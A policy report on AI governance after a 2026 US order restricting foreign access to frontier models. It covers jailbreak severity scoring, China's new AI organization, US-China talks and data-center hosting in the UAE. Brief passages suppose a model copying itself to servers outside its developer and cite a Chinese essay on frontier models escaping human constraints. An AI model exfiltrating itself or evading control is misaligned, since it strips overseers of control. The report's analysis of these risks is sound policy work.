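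The draft scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only one behavior. With a shared scale like this, the government and the company could have argued on June 12 about how the technique scored, and not only about whether to trust each other.

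The new classifier and the draft scale are both safety norms as this report uses the term. The classifier applies to everyone who uses Fable 5, so a programmer in Jakarta now gets more refusals because of an agreement between an American company and American agencies. Anthropic hopes that the scale and its own cooperation with Washington will be the start of a template for global coordination. It names several American companies as drafters of the scale, but no foreign government.

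### What allied governments said and did

Allied governments reacted mildly in public. Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, described the controls as "teething problems" and told a defense conference that Australia should build some agency in AI. Leaders raised the matter on the sidelines of the G7 summit, and Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would keep access to future models. All of this comes from the United States Studies Centre article *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why*, which recommends that Australia lobby similarly.

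Allies do not appear to have influenced the decision to impose the order, its terms or its end. Britain had perhaps the best claim to be consulted, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the directive made no exception for British users. The reported talks over the following two weeks involved Anthropic, Amazon and US agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government", and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spoke of a "foundation of America First". Allies may have pressed their case in private, which the administration would have had little reason to publicize. But the commitments that ended the controls did not include the whitelist Britain wanted or anything else an ally is known to have requested.

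Anthropic had far more influence than the allies. For ten weeks it had worked with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on the approach behind the June 2 executive order, and it proposed much of what followed the directive. Of the four levels of influence, the allies reached the level of being heard, while Anthropic reached the level of helping to shape the text.

Britain and Australia asked for access to the models, but a place on a whitelist would not have given them any say over which tests a model must pass or which jailbreaks justify a recall. Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, expected an American licensing regime for models that would be "informal, with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Foreign governments would find such a regime especially hard to influence because there would be no draft rules to comment on.

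### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a repeat would hurt depends on what else is available. Winter-Levy and his co-authors reduce this to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open models or other cheap substitutes. Progress can be fast or slow and the gap large or small, which gives four combinations, though the authors caution that the variables are linked and that the world could move from one combination to another.

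The paper calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". A few companies build systems that others can't easily copy, because progress depends on huge amounts of compute and because the companies have learned to stop distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and American models pull away from Chinese ones. The US government then has both good reason and the means to restrict the best models. Government agencies in allied countries might still have access, but the public would not. The paper identifies the beginnings of this world in the June order and advises middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

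The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their names fit the remaining combinations of the two variables fairly well. Those variables alone imply a good deal about a country that depends on foreign models.

Tiered Access fits best if progress is slow and the gap is large. The best models would remain well ahead, but governments would have time to bargain. A country's main concern would be which tier it belonged to, as with the three groups of countries in the Diffusion Rule.

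Transform or Die suits fast progress with a small gap between the best models and cheap substitutes. A shutoff by Washington would then matter much less, and the difficulty would be adapting an economy and its defenses quickly enough. Dangerous abilities would also reach everyone soon after they appeared, and no government, including the American one, could contain them by withholding a model.

If progress were slow and the gap small, good models would be cheap and available almost everywhere, and the countries that used them best would gain the most. This matches Adopt for Advantage, and dependent countries would have the least to fear in this scenario.

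The June episode is evidence for more than one of these scenarios. Anthropic's tests suggest a small gap for the tasks in the Amazon report, since a Chinese model could do them too. The reason for restricting Mythos, though, was that no other model matched it at complex attacks. The gap evidently differs by task and may be largest for the abilities that governments most want to control.

The authors argue that chokepoints in the supply chain are useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI most threatens a middle power's standing. They also recommend gathering information and keeping options open, but warn that a country that waits for certainty may act too late. One of their examples of an early bet that paid off is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

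### Australia and managed dependence

Australia buys nearly all its advanced AI from American companies, hosts many of their data centers, and is a close military ally of the United States. The June order started an argument there about whether Australia should bargain for access or build its own AI.

The United States Studies Centre favours bargaining, and its case starts with cost. The most detailed Australian proposal calls for spending A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", while one estimate puts the cost of frontier development at around US$500 billion. In a June interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, the policy writer Anton Leicht gave a similar figure for a group of allied democracies to build a model together over four years, and thought this probably would not happen. Building computing capacity in Australia would not end its dependence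 on American technology either, because the chips would still be American designs.

The center therefore proposes managed dependence: accepting reliance on the United States and making good terms of access an explicit policy goal. Australia would seek a technology agreement with the US government that names access to frontier AI as a priority and exempts Australia from export controls on models. The agreement should stand alone, because Washington was able to suspend a similar deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues. Australia would also ask the leading AI developers for the same models at the same time as American customers, and offer cloud companies land, energy and planning approvals in exchange for guaranteed capacity.

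Australia's bargaining power would come from things the American AI industry needs and can't easily replace or get elsewhere. The center's best candidates are processed critical minerals, data center capacity and expertise in testing models for national security risks. China produces 98% of the world's gallium, which chipmakers use, so an allied source would be valuable. The center does not want Australia to threaten to withhold anything, arguing that a threat would destroy the trust that makes a close ally valuable. It cites the AUKUS pact, under which the United States shares defense technology, as proof that trust can bring benefits.

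Critics doubt that the terms would hold. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* says that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty" and argues that a country should not rely on negotiated access for its most critical systems. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* recommends a model that Australia owns and runs, even if it is weaker, and a reserved share of the computing capacity that foreign companies build there. The center answers that a weaker model is no substitute for important tasks such as finding malware. That is persuasive for cyber defense, but much less so for a tax office or a hospital that mainly needs its software to keep working.

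The June 12 order is also a difficult case for managed dependence. Australia had already signed an agreement with Anthropic on safety cooperation, and Britain had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a company's promise can't override an order from its own government. An exemption from the order would not have helped ordinary Australian users either, because Americans were exempt and still lost access to the models. An exemption might have helped a specific body such as the Australian Signals Directorate, which Washington could have approved by name, as it did with American organizations on June 26.

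Even under the best version of the bargain, Australia would be well supplied but would follow rules set by others. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* argues that promoting norms works in forums where the rules are still open to influence, and works less well where export licenses and access to compute decide the outcome. Testing expertise is the one asset on the center's list that bears directly on safety rules. If American officials came to rely on Australian evaluations, Australia could affect which findings lead to a recall. But Britain's experience in June suggests that testing a model gives a country no say in who may use it.

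## China's offer to other countries and its talks with the United States

China has the only large stock of compute outside the United States, and its developers work close to the frontier. It can therefore regulate advanced AI without American approval, and it could supply compute to countries that don't want to depend on American companies. But its chip industry can't meet demand at home. China mostly offers other countries models that anyone can download, training for officials and engineers, and membership in a new international organization in Shanghai.

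### Few chips to spare

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Chinese operators disclose little, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips and could together support 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips the company had available as each building opened, assuming four months between sale and installation.

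Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. By this method, they hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. The 90% range for the Horinger estimate is 36,000 to 141,000, and even at the top of that range the site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

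One of China's largest AI sites thus holds less than twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have let Malaysia import.

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. A 910C has about three quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 has about two and a half times that of an H100, so replacing one B200 takes more than three 910Cs. Multiplying performance by production, Somala and Bye (2026) found in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei plans stronger chips and larger linked systems, but Epoch AI thinks its output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

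Huawei planned to sell AI chips abroad but shelved the plan because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. For now, a government that Washington denies AI chips can't simply turn to Huawei.

### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep using them regardless of relations between its government and the developer's. The order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have affected a copy already stored on a server in Jakarta.

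A copy of a Chinese model may still run on American chips, since American cloud companies host Chinese models for their customers. A Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips depends less on American developers, but its access to the chips still depends on American export law.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. The June episode showed that the gap varies by task. A Chinese model could find the flaws in the Amazon report, but no Chinese model matched Mythos at complex attacks.

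Open weights also change who can apply a safety norm, and when. Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every user of Fable 5. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards and ignore updates, so the developer mainly has to act before release. Before the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot decided how much caution was enough for everyone who would later run the model, much as Anthropic and American agencies had decided for users of Fable 5.

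### From an initiative to an organization

President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. China (2025) resubmitted it to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025. The initiative opens with the claim that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity, and calls on countries to give development and security equal weight.

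Some of the principles concern safety. They call for developers to keep AI under human control and make their systems open to review, and for governments to test systems according to their risk. Other principles are plainly about the United States, although the text doesn't name it. In these, China objects to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and to monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. China also wants developing countries to have a larger voice, and it supports talks at the UN on an international body to govern AI.

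China followed this with an action plan, released on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about development, including digital infrastructure, shared data, open-source software, energy use and training for poorer countries. In the point on safety, China calls on governments to assess risks, sort AI systems by type and level of danger, build ways to test them, and share information about threats. That point sets no threshold at which a model becomes dangerous, no deadline, and no one to check compliance, so a government could endorse the whole plan without changing anything its developers do.

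On the same day China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it has since set about creating.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization is today

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among them. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan also signed. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

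By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said the organization was still in preparation, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

None of the members named in these announcements was among the 18 allies that could buy chips freely under the Diffusion Rule. Two founding members, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries that the November US rule singled out, though there is no public sign that their membership influenced that choice.

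The founding agreement covers the organization's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision procedure and membership. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, also for Xinhua, set out three priorities:

- It will help developing countries build up their own AI abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
- It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects.
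- It will support the UN's role in governing AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also mentions harmonizing technical standards and making systems work together.

None of the organization's announced functions would let it inspect a developer, delay a model or penalize a member. Xinhua's reporters describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and say membership won't place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its dealings with others. That assurance makes joining easy, but it also suggests that China doesn't intend the organization to restrain any country's AI industry, including its own.

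The July and November reports give no budget. The most concrete resource is a separate promise by Xi of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year.

The organization's aims and priorities barely address catastrophic risk. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it aims to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and "safe" could mean almost anything. None of its three priorities covers testing frontier models, reporting dangerous incidents or work on loss of control. Members could add these later, perhaps through the work on technical standards, but so far the organization focuses mainly on access to AI.

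The organization's relation to the UN is ambiguous. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, notes that it operates outside the UN system and links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. Yet the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. China has also sought influence through votes in the General Assembly, so it does not seem to be abandoning the UN for the new organization.

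### A dialogue inside the trade talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct government talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

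The talks resumed because of President Trump's visit to China from May 13 to 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a few days later that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. The White House made no formal announcement at first, so Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pieced together the American side from interviews. In one of them, on Fox News, Trump was asked about guardrails and answered, "We talked about it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more enthusiastic and counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

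China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it at a briefing, along with progress on tariffs and plans for a trade council and an investment council, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), a Slashdot post citing Reuters, reported that the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel.

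Bessent said in November that the dialogue had been launched and that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of November 17, the next round had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

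If a Chinese developer discovered that one of its models had copied itself to servers outside the company, a working channel would let Beijing tell Washington within hours. But unless the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident, Beijing could decide that this one isn't, and no published term obliges either government to tell a third country. Kenya might not be warned, even if a hospital in Nairobi were running the same model.

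No other state is known to have taken part in the talks. Washington and Beijing chose the agenda, and a trade negotiation between two countries has no role for observers. Holding the AI talks within a trade negotiation also ties them to a relationship that could break down over tariffs.

American analysts disagree about how much to expect from the talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, without a negotiated agreement. They want both sides to send technical experts as well as senior officials, because they think the Geneva meeting stalled without the right mix. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, since disputes over these could prevent progress on the rest. This is sensible advice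 for two rivals, but the three excluded topics are the ones that most affect countries not taking part in the talks.

Before the May summit, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He favored narrow talks combined with the strictest possible export controls, which he expected to change China's calculations over time. The September agreement is not enough to show whether he was right. China agreed to a channel for warnings, but the channel has no threshold and no staff, so it requires very little of either government.

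The Carnegie Endowment (2026) was more hopeful, arguing in May that this was a much better time for such talks than 2024. Some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, need every country to take part, and Carnegie expected the United States and China to "build the foundation for everyone else". Other governments would then join a system whose main terms the two had already settled. Several proposed treaties led by the two powers have the same structure.

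### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His comment appears in *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

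Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on what the leadership takes seriously, so the essay is evidence that Beijing doesn't regard loss of control as a purely Western worry. It is weaker evidence about policy, because the journal can't bind a ministry or a company and the World AI Cooperation Organization's three priorities include nothing similar. McGuire could also reply that a government may sincerely fear a risk and still use talks about it to win concessions on chips.

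### A wider choice or a second set of rules

Leaders who support the new organization present it as giving more countries a say. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres at the opening of the Shanghai conference: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that the organization could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. The RCC, six of whose member states belong to the organization, expects it to help produce balanced rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity.

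Chinese models are the best evidence for this view. A country that can run a good one is less exposed to the next American shutoff and has an alternative when it bargains with American companies. *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind* (2026), a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP of a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht, lists playing the two powers against each other as an option for middle powers. Huawei's chip shortage limits that tactic. Brazil can credibly threaten to switch to Chinese models, but not to Chinese chips, because Huawei isn't exporting them.

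The opposite view is that China is recruiting members for its own rules. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes two diverging paths for AI governance, one centered on the new organization and the other on American export controls. China proposed the organization, hosts it and supplies most of the technology that its members are likely to share. If the members harmonize their technical standards, Chinese companies will probably have written the first drafts, and leaving will be expensive for a country that has built its public services around those standards. Washington tried something similar with the Diffusion Rule's condition on Chinese chips. If both powers set such terms, other countries may have to choose between them.

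The first view describes more of what has happened so far, because the organization has issued no standards. Countries do have a wider choice, but only of suppliers. A country that switches from an American model to a Chinese one relies on safety decisions made in Beijing and at companies such as Moonshot instead of those made in San Francisco and Washington, and its own government has no part in either.

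The organization could change this if its members used it to discuss what Chinese developers should test before they publish a model. The outcome would then depend largely on the decision procedure in the founding agreement, and on whether Indonesia or Brazil could put such a question on the agenda when China preferred not to.

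## The United Arab Emirates and other hosts of foreign data centers

Most countries can't make advanced AI chips or frontier models, but many can offer land, electricity and fast permits for data centers. Some governments hope that hosting foreign companies' compute will give them a say in how those companies use it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a small, rich Gulf state, is a good test of that hope because it is planning the largest AI campus outside the United States.

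### Counting cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where cloud companies keep their AI chips. It lists every cloud region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and the Nvidia chips each region offered in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centers in one area, and customers choose which region their work runs in. The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had AI chips.

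The researchers then sorted countries by their best chip. Fifteen countries besides the United States and China had chips from 2020 or later, which are powerful enough for training, and they called this group the Compute North. The Compute South was the 13 countries with only a 2017 chip, which is better suited to running finished models. All other countries were in the Compute Desert, including the UAE, whose three cloud regions offered no AI chips.

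The classes matter on the premise that a state can enforce rules more easily on its own territory than elsewhere. A country that hosts compute should therefore be able to impose its rules on whoever uses it. A government in the Compute North could, for example, require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts. Governments in the Compute South would have less influence over how companies develop models, but they could decide which models run locally.

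The census counted regions, not chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counted as much as one with tens of thousands. It also left out Google's own chips and companies' private clusters. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed expected better data to show a wider American lead. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also pointed out that their study had a bigger gap because it did not consider the nationality of the cloud companies, which must obey their home governments as well as their host governments.

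### Territory, operator and chipmaker

A later paper by the same group, *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory and also the nationality of the companies that own the data centers and supply the chips. The new census added three European providers and found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. But only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centers run by domestic cloud companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

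Richardson and colleagues measured how often the operator is foreign. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. They checked the sources by hand and searched Google and industry databases when the tool found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

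American companies operated only 18% of these projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of all investment, and the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%. The search may also have missed ordinary commercial data centers, which are not called sovereign and which American cloud companies often run.

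From this the researchers estimated that American law might reach 76% of the world's compute. They took the 54% of data center capacity that an industry estimate places in the United States and added 48% of the rest. Replacing the 54% with Epoch AI's newer figure of 72% for AI compute would raise the result to about 85%, or about 81% if American companies operate nothing in China.

The legal basis for the second part is the nationality principle, which allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The US government could use it to require American operators to keep records on customers, check developers' promises about compute use or enforce restrictions. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments.

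The EU has tried to respond with its planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four tiers of required European ownership, with the strictest rules for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press. American companies sell "sovereign" products that promise more local control, but Stanford HAI found that these often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. Changing a data center's operator would not change its chips, and the chips were American designs in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

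### The UAE's chip agreements

American officials have long worried about the UAE's ties to China. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business both operate there, and Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who described organized smuggling of AI chips to China through countries including the UAE. When the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, it required G42, the country's leading AI company, to cut ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

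President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the unveiling of the AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. That phase would have more than three times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners, under a technology agreement between the two governments. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the deals from Trump's Gulf tour could bring more than a million advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

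The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures" to keep chips from being diverted to unapproved users. But a group of Democratic senators called the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, The Cipher Brief reported.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). If a GB300 performs about as well as the B200, an earlier chip of the same generation, each allowance equals roughly 87,500 H100s. That is nearly twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole UAE over three years.

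A larger change came in July 2026, when BIS let some recipients in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a license. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and a related company, Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027.
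- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the country still needs a license. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that an exporter must check every end user against the list, not only the purchaser. Approval doesn't override American restrictions on particular uses and users. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help monitor the trade.

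To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply again. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the US commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the UAE government no part in that decision, even though it concerns companies operating in the UAE.

The same rule eased controls on drones, rockets, satellites and military equipment as well as chips. Its stated reasons are Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help in the war against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), it is unclear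 what the United States got in return for loosening the chip controls.

### Better terms of supply, but no safety rule

The UAE has done better than most countries that depend on American chips. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule put it in the middle group of countries, whose chip imports were capped, and 18 months later its government could import chips without a license. Malaysia and Brazil, which started in the same group, now have new license requirements. The UAE probably influenced the text of the July rule, which names the country's leading AI company and refers to the 2025 agreement.

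That text covers who may have chips and doesn't mention testing models, dangerous abilities or loss of human control. The commitments against diversion might keep some chips away from people who would misuse them, but they address an American concern, and the UAE accepted them to get its supply of chips. Judging by these agreements, the UAE has not shaped a safety norm.

Could the UAE later use its position to influence AI safety rules? Vili Lehdonvirta has compared countries that host compute to oil producers, which have had an outsized influence on world affairs because they control access to a critical resource. The comparison fits a chipmaker better than a host, because an oil state owns its oil, whereas the UAE has land, electricity and capital but must keep importing chips to replace aging ones. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States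 has the stronger hand because only it can currently provide high-end chips at scale. Huawei has few to spare. A 2025 plan to install its AI chips in Malaysia, the first outside China, involved just 3,000, according to Just Security.

A host that wants more data centers also has a reason not to ask for much. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, modeled what a 100-megawatt data center would earn over its lifetime in ten countries. The most important factor was how soon the center could start running. The UAE ranked first, partly because officials there can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. A typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

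In the model, each year of delay costs an American data center about 5.5% of its lifetime value, and the UAE's total advantage over the United States is worth 3.5%. A safety review that held up new Emirati sites for most of a year would therefore eliminate that advantage. The UAE could legally require such a review, but it would be giving up part of what attracts the companies.

The model's baseline leaves out the war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE site. If the conflict delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth of the ten countries, and its bargaining position would presumably weaken too.

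### Who could stop a data center in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a French developer is training a model on Nvidia chips in a data center that Microsoft runs outside Abu Dhabi. Halfway through, testers find that the model gives useful help with building a biological weapon. Several governments might want to stop the training, and each would have to rely on a different kind of law.

The UAE has the simplest legal basis for regulating a data center on its soil. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens within its borders, so the government could order the data center to close under its own law or have the state-owned utility cut the power. But a developer training a model there could take a saved copy and continue elsewhere. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that training compute has stayed concentrated in the United States partly because developers can usually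 send such work there without losing much performance.

The United States could act through the chips, the operator or the model:

- **Chips:** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could use it to take Microsoft off the approved list and stop new deliveries, but this wouldn't obviously reach chips that are already installed and in permitted use. If the customer were Chinese and large enough, the November 2026 rule on rented compute would apply, but this customer is French.
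- **Operator:** Microsoft has to obey American law in Abu Dhabi too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators obtain data that the company stores abroad, but that law is for gathering evidence and can't halt a training run. The president would more likely need the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, he could forbid Microsoft to deal with the developer.
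- **Model:** In June 2026 the government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this model isn't American. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have applied, but it is gone.

France could order the developer itself to stop, because the nationality principle works for France as well.

Suppose the UAE wanted AI training at a Microsoft data center there to continue and Washington wanted it to stop. Microsoft would probably obey Washington, because most of its business and assets are under American jurisdiction. The UAE could seize the building, but it would have to run it without Microsoft's software and staff, and eventually without replacement chips. If the UAE ordered a stop instead, Microsoft couldn't keep the site open, because the UAE controls the land and electricity. Unlike the UAE's power, which is limited to sites on its territory, Washington's authority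 over Microsoft also covers the company's data centers in other countries.

If G42 ran the site instead, Washington would have less direct authority over the operator. The July rule could change that, because G42 can keep its license-free status by becoming an American company.

Neither government's power to stop the training determines how the model should be tested. The UAE could set testing requirements for data centers on its territory, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest hosts might, but a developer that objected could rent compute elsewhere.

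### Building or pooling compute

A country acting alone has little chance of becoming independent. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies its dependencies, spreads them over several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching between them easier. This resembles the managed dependence proposed for Australia, but with less reliance on Washington.

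In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) went further and proposed that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers pool what needs scale, namely large training runs, compute, energy investment and testing, while keeping national control over applications. Governments would guarantee a market for one another's companies by promising to buy from them.

The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute may together spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. The EU plans to build up to seven AI "gigafactories" with as much as €10 billion in public money and, it hopes, at least €20 billion from private investors. Even if Europe spent all of it in one year, it would be about 5% of the American figure. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI, a narrower goal than matching the frontier, would need several hundred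 billion dollars over several years, but that the most plausible European and national programs could provide tens of billions.

The pooled compute would also remain under some American control. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would still expose it to American jurisdiction. Brookings suggests jointly buying reserves of chips, supporting other chipmakers and keeping open-weight models as a fallback, but accepts that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute.

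Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would speed up permits and grid connections, invest in one another's data centers, and agree on common standards for transparency and incident reporting. In return for hosting data centers, members would gain a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must run. They argue that governments can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in their country than with one serving customers from another continent.

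This is plausible for a large host, but few democracies outside the United States are large hosts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined have less compute than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. They acknowledge that when an American company builds a data center abroad, the site remains largely foreign-operated from the host country's perspective, and the host doesn't automatically control the models trained there. If American companies built most of the new sites, the coalition would extend the US government's legal reach as well as its allies' influence.

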